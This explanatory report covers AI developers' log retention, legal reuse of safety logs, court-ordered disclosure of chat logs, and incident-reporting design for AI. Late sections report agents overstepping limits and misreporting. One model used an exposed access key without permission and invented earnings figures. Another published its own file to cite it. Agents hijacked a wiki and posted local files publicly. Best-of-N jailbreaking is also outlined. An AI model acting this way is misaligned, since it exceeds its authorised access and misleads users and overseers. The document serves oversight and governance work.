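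The GDPR treats reusing personal data for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, and it lets a company keep the data longer if it uses it only for such work. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use data that no longer identifies anyone if they can do the study that way. If they can't, pseudonymisation is one measure they can use, though pseudonymised data still counts as personal data.

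Recital 159, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, supports a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes privately funded work. A developer's study of how agents misbehave could well qualify, but a study of which customers might pay for a more expensive plan probably wouldn't, even if the team called it research.

### Three proposed reuses

Suppose the developer's safety log holds the shipping company's run, including the engineer's instruction, the company's code and the password to the customer database.

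The training team asks for the run because near misses make good training examples. The developer collected the log to detect and investigate harm, while the team wants a better product, so the link between the purposes is weak. The engineer had no reason to expect this use, and its consequences are hard to undo. Anthropic's consumer terms acknowledge that when someone withdraws permission, the company can't remove their data from models it has already trained. The developer should refuse unless the customer agrees. It has a better case for using the run to train a small classifier that detects the same misconduct, because this use is close to the original purpose and can be explained to customers in advance. The developer should still remove the password.

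Suppose a research team wants to know how often agents use passwords they find by accident. The GDPR's allowance for research helps the team reuse the logs, but data minimisation still applies. The researchers need only the model version, the type of file and whether the agent used the password, so the safety team can extract those fields and leave out everything else, including the code. The allowance also doesn't release the developer from a contract that forbids this reuse. Even a lawful study would have a poor sample if the log holds only flagged runs.

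The third request would reuse research data for enforcement. Researchers have used a model to label 3,000 random runs, and the enforcement team wants to suspend every account whose run the model marked as a violation. Suppose 1% of the runs are real violations, and the model catches 80% of these and wrongly marks 2% of the others. It would mark 24 real violations and 59 other runs, so 71% of the suspensions would be mistakes. Researchers can correct an estimated violation rate for such errors, but the correction doesn't show which suspensions are mistaken. Under Recital 162, companies also should not use personal data processed for statistics to support decisions about a particular person. The research allowance depends on the work having no such effect, so a developer that punishes people based on its samples weakens its claim to the allowance.

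The argument for this reuse is that a developer looks negligent if its researchers see someone planning an attack and do nothing. A narrow exception, written before the study starts, can cover such cases. If a researcher sees a threat to someone's life, they pass the run number to the safety team, which uses its own records to decide what to do. Researchers leave ordinary violations in the sample.

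### What developers publish

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the companies remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. For businesses that use Claude through its programming interface (API), Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* starts the 30 days when the company receives or generates the text. Google keeps activity in Gemini, its consumer assistant, for 18 months unless the user changes the setting, according to its *Gemini*.

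Google (2025) told Gemini users that it would still save their chats for up to 72 hours if they turned the activity setting off. It also said that it would keep chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, without a link to the user's account, even after the user deleted their activity. Terms.Law, a legal information site, still gave the three-year figure in 2026. Google (2026) explains that when the setting is off, it still uses chats to respond and to protect itself, its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers.

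| Service | Data | Period | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chat history; longer for security or legal duties |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Safety |
| OpenAI: API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default | Enforcing its policies and reducing harmful use |
| OpenAI: API | Data that a feature needs in order to work | From nothing to "until deleted", depending on the feature | Fulfilling the request |
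| OpenAI: API with zero retention | Images that may show child sexual abuse | No fixed period | Manual review and legally required reports |
| Anthropic: Claude, consumer plans | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chat history |
| Anthropic: Claude, consumer plans | De-identified chats, with permission | Up to 5 years | Training models |
| Anthropic: Claude, consumer plans | Flagged chats; their classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years | Enforcing its policies |
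| Anthropic: API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Longer to enforce its policies or obey the law |
| Anthropic: most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Detecting misuse across many requests |
| Google: Gemini | Saved activity | 18 months by default | Chat history and, depending on settings, improving its AI |
| Google: Gemini | Chats that reviewers have read | Up to 3 years | Improving its machine learning |

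A 30-day retention period can mean different things. For ChatGPT and Claude consumers, it starts when they delete a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can stay for years. Thirty days is normally the maximum for OpenAI's API logs, but the minimum for Anthropic's most capable models. API customers who read only the abuse-monitoring terms may also overlook a second copy of their text. OpenAI, for example, keeps uploaded files and conversations until the customer deletes them.

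If these companies discovered incidents at the rate in the earlier example, they would discover 63% of them after a 30-day log had been deleted. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats much longer, but it keeps a chat that the user deletes only if a classifier flags it before the company erases it. An incident that no classifier detects is likely to be among the last that anyone discovers, and by then the chat may be gone.

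Anthropic's different retention periods for content and scores are a sensible example of keeping a reduced record for longer. The main weakness of this approach is that after two years, the score may still count against someone, but nobody can reread the chat to check whether the flag was right. Under these terms, the longest fixed period for keeping anyone's actual words is five years, and it is for training rather than safety.

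### Zero retention for powerful models

Businesses with sensitive data often arrange *zero data retention*, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six of them by November. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's August announcement that it would keep offering zero retention by monitoring conversations differently.

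Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. A monitor that discards each request after checking it has no way to link these odd prompts to one another.

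This is a good argument for keeping some recent history, but it doesn't justify 30 days in particular. Software could detect hundreds of similar prompts within an hour, while an espionage campaign, another of Anthropic's examples, might last for months.

Banks, hospitals and law firms found retention by an outside company difficult because they have their own rules about who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and pays the cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends its flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic. Until the system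 is ready, some customers can use some models with zero retention for internal work.

OpenAI describes a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to take action against an account, and a customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the content. The API terms also let OpenAI withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

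Both designs protect confidentiality better than a central log, but they make an investigation depend on the customer. Suppose a bank's agent submits false reports to a public agency. The developer knows that an alert occurred and how severe it was, but the instruction and the agent's reasoning are in the bank's account, and the bank may be liable for what they show. If the customer is misusing the model, it receives the detailed alert about its own misuse. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring customers by contract to preserve flagged runs for a set period and name someone who can release them.

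### When a court needs the logs

A court order also overrides a deletion rule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

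OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. But The New York Times still wanted data from April to September, so OpenAI announced in October that it would keep a limited set. The set excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and only a small legal and security team could open it. A chat that someone deleted in June, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, might therefore still have been on OpenAI's servers that autumn.

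A second dispute concerned older chats. The Times had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected this, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

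In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs that predate its filter to stop models reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she left the plaintiffs' request for sanctions undecided. The case was still running at the end of October 2026, and the main dispute was whether training on published text is fair use.

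The plaintiffs want the logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. According to Futurism, they also argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may delete their chats afterwards, so the surviving chats would be a biased sample. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* adds that Wang considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence.

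In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI replies that these users have nothing to do with the lawsuit and should control their own conversations. The argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, though the company has an interest in the outcome. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages, and these users had no chance to object. The judges thought the protections were adequate. OpenAI removed or masked identifying details, a protective order restricts what the plaintiffs may do with the chats, and technical controls are meant to stop them from copying irrelevant ones. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

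The plaintiffs have the better statistical argument about the sample. A search for their names would miss an article that ChatGPT reproduced without naming its source. The sample size is also defensible. If one chat in 100,000 reproduces an article, 20 million chats would contain about 200 examples, while 200,000 chats would contain only about two. The order to preserve everything is harder to defend. A random sample of the deleted chats would have addressed the concern about paywalls, and OpenAI could have deleted the rest as it had promised.

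The case adds another drawback to long retention, since a court can order a developer to produce whatever it has stored. One company's disclosure can also be used to argue that another should disclose. OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. If a developer deletes logs once a lawsuit looks likely, a court may punish it for destroying evidence. A short retention period is therefore best chosen before any dispute, with the reasons recorded in writing.

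### Records, keys and readers

The developer of the web-browsing agent could combine short and long retention like this:

| Record | Contents | Period | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Instruction, pages, forms, reasoning, tool calls | 30 days | Investigators, on-call safety staff and the two analysts |
| Reduced record | Run number, coded account, times, websites, refusals, classifier scores, model version | 12 months | Monitoring staff |
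| Held cases | Full record of runs that an investigation or lawsuit needs | Until a named owner releases them, with a review every 90 days | Investigators or lawyers on the case |
| Research sample | Labels and general fields from random runs, without accounts | 5 years | Research staff |

If half of the undiscovered incidents come to light every 45 days, investigators will have the full record for 37% of them and only the reduced record for nearly all the rest. Suppose a police force complains after 72 days. The reduced record shows which run sent the form, when, and with which model, but not the instruction or the page the agent had read. Investigators can therefore confirm what happened but can't tell why. The developer can narrow this gap by keeping the full record for 180 days whenever an agent sends a form to a public body, though this rule covers only a danger the staff have already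 thought of.

A hold stops deletion of the runs that an investigation or lawsuit needs, but it can't recover a log that has already expired or was never stored. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes organisations that took three days to discover they couldn't find their logs or had never stored them. She was talking about employees' unapproved use of AI, but a developer could make the same mistake. It can check once a quarter by trying to retrieve a random run from 29 days ago. Holds also tend to outlast their reason, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving one in place. Giving each hold a named owner and a review date makes this less likely.

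Each record should have its own encryption key, so that a researcher's login can't open the full record. If the developer also uses a new key for each day's logs and destroys it after 30 days, forgotten backups become unreadable too. Separate keys don't stop an authorised reader from copying what they see. The monitoring software is another weak point because it has to read everything, so anyone who takes it over can too, and after the summer of 2026 that includes the developer's own agents.

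Anthropic restricts human reading of its most capable models' logs to a few approved reviewers and records every access in a separate log that the reviewers can't alter. This access log deters unjustified reading and helps establish afterwards who saw what, but it doesn't prevent such reading and is of little use if nobody checks it. Someone outside the safety team could pick 20 entries a month and ask which case justified each one.

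Before anyone uses a record for a new purpose, someone from outside the team that wants it should review the request. The factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR are a good basis for the review form, even where the GDPR doesn't apply. The form should also ask whether the team could manage with fewer fields. Approval should expire after, say, a year. A chief executive with a launch date can overrule an internal review, though publishing the number of requests and refusals would make that somewhat harder. A review also can't block a court order or undo a training run that has already used the data.

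None of these measures reliably prevents re-identification. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data that a company has pseudonymised or aggregated. Suppose the research sample describes a run in which an agent asked a named port about refrigerated cargo and, on 5 November, accidentally booked an inspection. The record doesn't name the customer, but if only five companies ship refrigerated goods through that port and an inspector visited one of them two days later, anyone who works there can identify the company.

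The developer can replace the port with "public body" and the date with "fourth quarter", which makes the match much harder but the record less useful. Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing data can leave too little detail to trace an incident. The risk of identification grows with time, because other data about the same people becomes public while the sample stays on file. A developer that keeps a sample for five years should therefore pay someone each year to try to identify the people in it, and remove or blur any fields that made identification possible.

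## Choosing between learning and accountability in reports to overseers

When a web-browsing agent books a port inspection without authorization, a regulator that hears about it could warn other developers so that their agents don't make the same mistake. It could also fine the developer for carelessness. A useful warning requires a candid explanation of how the mistake happened, and a developer that expects a fine has good reason not to be candid.

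Wei and Heim (2025) examined this problem in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* by reviewing research on incident reporting and comparing practice in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

### What the goal changes

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices. The first is its policy goal, which can be learning or accountability. *Learning* means using past incidents to improve products and prevent further harm. *Accountability* means holding someone responsible for harm through penalties or corrective orders, which may also deter negligence. The other six choices are who reports to whom, what type of incident the system covers (safety, rights or security), how close to harm an event has to come to be covered, whether reporting is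 compulsory, who knows the reporter's name, and what the recipient does with the report.

They distinguish four stages of closeness to harm. An agent's ability to submit forms without asking is a hazard, which becomes a hazardous situation once customers use the agent on live websites. If a control blocks a form, that is a near miss, and if a form sends an inspector on a wasted trip, that is a harm event. Hazards and hazardous situations are conditions rather than events, so an overseer is more likely to hear of them from testers than from an incident log.

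The goal tends to determine the other choices:

| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees and companies, including those who made the mistake | Companies with a legal duty, victims and members of the public |
| Who receives the report | Often a body that can't punish anyone | A regulator |
| Type of incident | Any type with lessons for others | The types that the law covers |
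| Closeness to harm | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Compulsion | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Names | Confidential or removed | The company is named; a complainant may stay anonymous |
| What follows | Warnings and shared analysis | Audits, orders and fines |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. In nuclear power, for example, American companies must report to a regulator that can punish them, while governments share lessons through three separate systems at the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is good evidence that countries and agencies prefer to separate the two goals, but weaker evidence that a combined system must fail, because Wei and Heim compared designs and did not measure results. They also didn't weigh the drawbacks of incident reporting against its benefits.

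Having more than one channel also helps an overseer hear about more incidents. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that relies on complaints from the public will therefore miss most problems unless companies pass on the complaints they receive. But too many channels also cause problems. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard avoids this with a single contact point that forwards reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious ships to the right agency. The port's manager would benefit from a similar contact point, because she can't be expected to know which office handles a booking made by a machine.

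An overseer can write an objective for each goal, just as a developer does for its logs. For accountability:

> The regulator decides within 30 days of a notice whether to open an inquiry. It opens one if the developer missed a legal deadline, failed to tell the people affected, or repeated a failure it had promised to fix. Otherwise, it files the notice.

For learning:

> Each month, the safety board decides which failures to warn all developers about. It issues a warning with a suggested test if the same cause appears in reports from two developers, or if one report describes a cause that other systems probably share. Otherwise, it keeps the report for comparison.

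The regulator needs dates, names and a record of promises, while the board needs causes and enough technical detail to write a test. The board could do most of its work without knowing which company sent the report.

### Two versions of one report

Suppose an engineer had warned the developer in August that its agent could submit forms to public bodies. A candid report on the port incident might read:

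> On 5 November our agent booked an inspection when the customer had only asked a question. An engineer had reported this weakness in August, but we put off the fix because it would have delayed a release. The monitor treated the port as an ordinary business because its list of public bodies was out of date.

After the company's lawyers have revised it, the report might read:

> On 5 November an automated process transmitted an unintended communication to a third-party website. The company has taken appropriate steps.

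Both versions may be true. Other developers can learn from the candid one to check their lists of public bodies and look for fixes that they have postponed. A regulator, or a port that wants its costs back, can also learn from it that the company knew of the danger for three months. The sentence about the delayed release is probably the most useful for prevention and also the most damaging in court.

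The company also has a reason to say nothing. Suppose a candid report would lead to $2 million in penalties and damages. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the incident, in which case it pays the same $2 million plus a $1 million fine for not reporting. Silence therefore costs $300,000 on average, compared with $2 million for reporting. To make silence the more expensive choice using the fine alone, the regulator would have to set it above $18 million, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

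More generally, let *D* be the cost of an admitted fault, *W* the part of it that the regulator waives for those who report, *q* the chance that someone else discovers the incident and *S* the extra penalty for silence. Reporting is cheaper when *D* − *W* < *q*(*D* + *S*), so the regulator can waive less when outside discovery is more likely. In the example, it has to waive more than $1.7 million of the $2 million if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only a little over $500,000 if the chance is 50%.

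Companies also consider their reputation, and some of their staff want to do the right thing, so they are less calculating than this arithmetic implies. But there is evidence that fear of liability discourages reporting. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly cite it as a main reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Such answers measure intentions rather than behaviour, and doctors have an interest in asking for protection.

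Fear of liability may affect the underlying records too. Cybersecurity research that Wei and Heim cite suggests that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately document less. If a developer responds to a reporting duty this way, the regulator gets a thin report and has no good log to check it against.

### How American aviation separates the two

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, the system followed the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that aviation organisations weren't sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because NASA does not regulate airlines.

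Under the system described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report form with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA's staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, they can contact the sender with questions before they stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and removes other details that could identify anyone. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly passes the de-identified information to the FAA. It also publishes its findings.

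The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement. It can still punish a violation that it discovers in some other way, but a pilot who produces the receipt may escape the penalty. The FAA may still record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and no sign that the person was unqualified;
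- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither confidentiality nor the waiver. NASA tells people not to submit them to ASRS and forwards any it receives to the responsible agencies with the names attached. ASRS analysts can't have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, because that would create a conflict of interest.

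In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting his own airspace violation. He had briefly flown without clearance into a corner of controlled airspace because another radio call drowned out the words that would have distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". A radar track could have shown the violation, but not what he thought the controller had told him. Other pilots could easily make the same mistake, so his explanation was more useful to aviation than a fine would have been.

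ASRS has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim conclude that it has produced safety information that wasn't available from other sources. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The number of reports doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevented or how often pilots make mistakes. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so the reports probably overrepresent violations that pilots think someone else saw.

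### Why AI developers are unlike pilots

Pilots have a strong reason to use ASRS because controllers can see many of their mistakes. A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that an AI overseer can't observe developers in this way, since the public often learns of an incident only when the developer chooses to disclose it. In the earlier formula, *q* is low for a developer, so even a generous waiver doesn't offer it much. If nobody else could discover the incident, a complete waiver would remove the legal penalty for reporting, but silence would carry no penalty either, and reporting would still take staff time and cause embarrassment. A safe harbour (a promise to spare a reporter some or all penalties) therefore depends on monitors, auditors or victims who could find the incident independently.

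Anonymity is also harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Anyone who reads a de-identified report from one of them has about a one in five chance of guessing the company by chance, and a detail such as "a state medical statistics portal" may identify it. Removing enough detail to protect the company could leave other developers with little to learn from. Employees are easier to protect in a large company, unless only six people knew about the incident.

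The FAA's conditions for a waiver also fit companies poorly. The agent may have acted against its instructions, but the developer's decision to run it without a monitor was deliberate. A pilot can go five years without a violation more easily than a company whose agents complete millions of runs a day, so the company could lose its protection after one finding. The 10-day limit is also a problem because it can start when someone *should* have known about the violation. When the false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic had the transcript, but nobody read it until September. A regulator might argue that the 10 days began in July, while the company would say September. An AI version would have to define when the period starts, for instance when a person or a monitor flags the run, and penalise poor monitoring separately.

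American railways copied the aviation model without much success. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. So a trustworthy recipient isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. AI developers compete and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. It also works closely with airlines, and the same arrangement in AI could let a few rich companies influence their regulator.

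An industry coalition proposed a similar approach to AI security in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which organisations could learn from security incidents in confidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would keep detailed records of what went wrong. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would tell customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, report an incident to the exchange within four business days, and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to certain limits.

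Those deadlines are stricter than some laws, but the exchange has no equivalent of NASA. CircleID's contributor objects that the participating companies would control it and governments would only be observers. He would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons, with only narrow and temporary exceptions, and would not let the company involved be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. This is a good rule, but with about five frontier labs, a published lesson will sometimes reveal which lab it came from.

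### The case against secrecy and immunity

Critics object that protected reporting helps the party that caused the harm. The port may have paid for an inspector's wasted day, and if the developer sends its only account to a confidential database, the port can't find out why the day was wasted or ask for the money back. A hospital or a police force in the same position might keep acting on false information. Immunity may also remove a reason to be careful, since a company could decide to report an occasional incident instead of paying for a good monitor.

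Wei and Heim review research that gives evidence for this view. In one study, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. Accountability can therefore prevent harm as well as punish it, and companies do exploit exemptions. Manufacturers have also used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

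AI developers' behaviour in 2026 also supports the critics. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other events, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. A reporting system that mainly made OpenAI more comfortable would not benefit the wiki's owner.

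Under a proposed framework for testing frontier models before release, the government's evaluator couldn't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other duties. If lawmakers weaken that liability to get better reports, developers may be under less pressure to obey those duties.

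These arguments against blanket immunity are convincing, but ASRS doesn't offer it. ASRS excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and the FAA can still investigate with its own evidence. An AI regulator could similarly be barred from using a developer's candid account to prove fault, but still be free to demand the original logs. The port could still sue, and the developer would have to notify it before qualifying for any protection.

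The critics' case is much weaker for near misses, which leave no victim to inform or compensate. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished for them. But if a company reports the same blocked action ten times and never fixes the cause, it seems the regulator should be able to penalise the failure to fix it. Otherwise, companies could avoid penalties by reporting a problem instead of fixing it.

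### What the report forms are good for

Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's report form with two proposed alternatives, one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They trace many of the differences to disagreement about what a report is for, and propose a form of their own.

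| Form | Distinctive fields | Best use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product's database ID, serial number and software version; brief account of the likely cause | Helping a regulator identify the product and follow the case | Considers mainly harm to users |
| OECD, 29 criteria | Context of use, autonomy, interacting systems, direct or contributing cause, groups affected | Comparing incidents across industries and countries | Requires judgements about causes early on |
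| CSET, proposed components | System and model documentation; severity and frequency of harm, and whether people can remedy it or opt out | Detailed oversight under a mandatory system | Takes a lot of work for a minor event |
| Sidhu and colleagues, template | Whether each date or number is known, estimated or unknown; suspected causes, including failures of governance | Sorting first reports, then adding causes later | Requires the reporter's name and has no separate field for the fix |

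The port's inspection shows how the two forms differ. From the Commission's form, an official could identify the agent and its version, and the dates of the event and its detection. But the port wasn't a user of the agent, so its lost time might not appear anywhere obvious on the form. The OECD's form would record that the agent acted with little supervision and interacted with the port's booking system. A researcher could then look for other incidents with the same combination.

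CSET's components come from a later proposal by Dixon and Frase, who want companies to report near misses and minor incidents as well as serious ones. They also ask for documents such as model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model. These documents help an official judge whether the developer knew of a weakness, but they are less help in explaining a particular run, because the developer wrote them beforehand.

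The template by Sidhu and colleagues follows five principles. Reports should come in linked stages, ask at first only for what a reporter can reasonably know, show uncertainty, use precise questions, and be easy for software to analyse. Reporters describe what the system did in one field, without causal explanations, and give suspected causes at the end. This order is sensible because on the second day the developer knows that the agent submitted a form but may only be guessing why.

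The last part of the template includes a box for "governance or policy gaps". The developer in the example should tick it because it had postponed the fix. But if the form goes to a regulator, ticking the box is close to confessing. The form also requires the reporter's full name and role. An overseer could solve this by splitting the form. The regulator would receive the dates, the system and the harm, and the learning body would receive the suspected causes without the names. Both parts would carry the same case number, which only the learning body could match to a company.

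This would slow the regulator somewhat, since it would have to investigate causes itself when it wanted to punish someone. It could also miss a pattern that can be seen only in the causes. The learning body should therefore be able to alert the regulator to an urgent hazard, as NASA does, without saying who reported it.

Whichever form an overseer chooses, how it defines the fields matters as much as which fields it includes. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, American car makers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to submit. They denied that defects were related to safety, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for defects it had disputed. "End date" on an AI report could similarly mean the day the developer stopped the agent, repaired it, or compensated the port. Sidhu and colleagues use the day the system returned to normal. That definition is clear,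 but it would let a company end the timeline before apologizing to the port.

### What developers have promised to disclose

Companies also publish some incidents voluntarily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said it was still improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. The institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, share information about vulnerabilities, threats to frontier models and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, so an unwanted port inspection would probably fall outside it.

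OpenAI went further on 16 September 2026. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it announced that it would track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, and published six reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes misalignment as behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.

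OpenAI sorts the cases into three tracks. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track with no deadline. So the incidents that harm outsiders most may have no publication deadline. That track could still work well if OpenAI published a short preliminary notice and a date for the next update.

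The six reports contain useful technical detail. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, one model was looking for earnings figures for a Californian county when it found an exposed access key and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had requested. Another model found the right answer to a question about lakes, but uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web page. Other developers can build tests from both cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes agents that had trouble sharing local files, so they put them on the public internet and passed the link around.

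OpenAI had discovered the cases involving the key and the lakes by 25 May and published them 114 days later, on 16 September. A case it discovered on 9 July took 69 days, and one from 9 August took 38. All of these would have missed a 12-business-day target, but OpenAI hadn't yet set one. The first batch therefore can't show whether the company will meet its deadlines. A fairer test is how soon it publishes cases it discovers after 16 September.

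The reports also don't show how often models misbehave, as OpenAI warns. According to NDTV, the company didn't present them as a complete account or as representative of the worst cases. Senior safety staff decide which cases to investigate, and the company decides which to publish. The reports may still be good enough for learning, since one well-described failure can be useful whether or not it is typical. They are much less useful for accountability, because an overseer can't tell whether OpenAI left out its most embarrassing cases. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

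Under the framework, OpenAI is willing to publish before it has fixed the behaviour, which many legal duties do not require. This lets other developers start looking for the same problem sooner. It also creates some risk when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, and an overseer might reasonably allow a delay in those cases.

### GovAI's proposed remedies

When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which cases to disclose. GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to the mandatory reporting systems in American states and the EU. Kara would have developers report near misses, as well as incidents from training, evaluation and internal use. He would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent, and rules on which data developers must preserve. He also proposes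 trials of safe harbours, and follow-up to make sure developers fix their failures and the whole industry learns from them.

The recommendation on near misses is contested. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make companies report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats from weapons of mass destruction, but let them choose whether to report near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours a mix of mandatory and voluntary reports, plus reports from the public.

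The main difficulty is the volume of reports. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If the ratio were the same in AI, a developer with 10 harmful events a year would have up to 3,000 near misses. Reviewing that many at half an hour each would occupy one official for most of a year. A government could hire enough officials to do this for five developers, but agents that retry a blocked action hundreds of times could push the number far higher. A workable rule might require a quarterly count of all near misses, with full reports only where luck or a single remaining control prevented harm.

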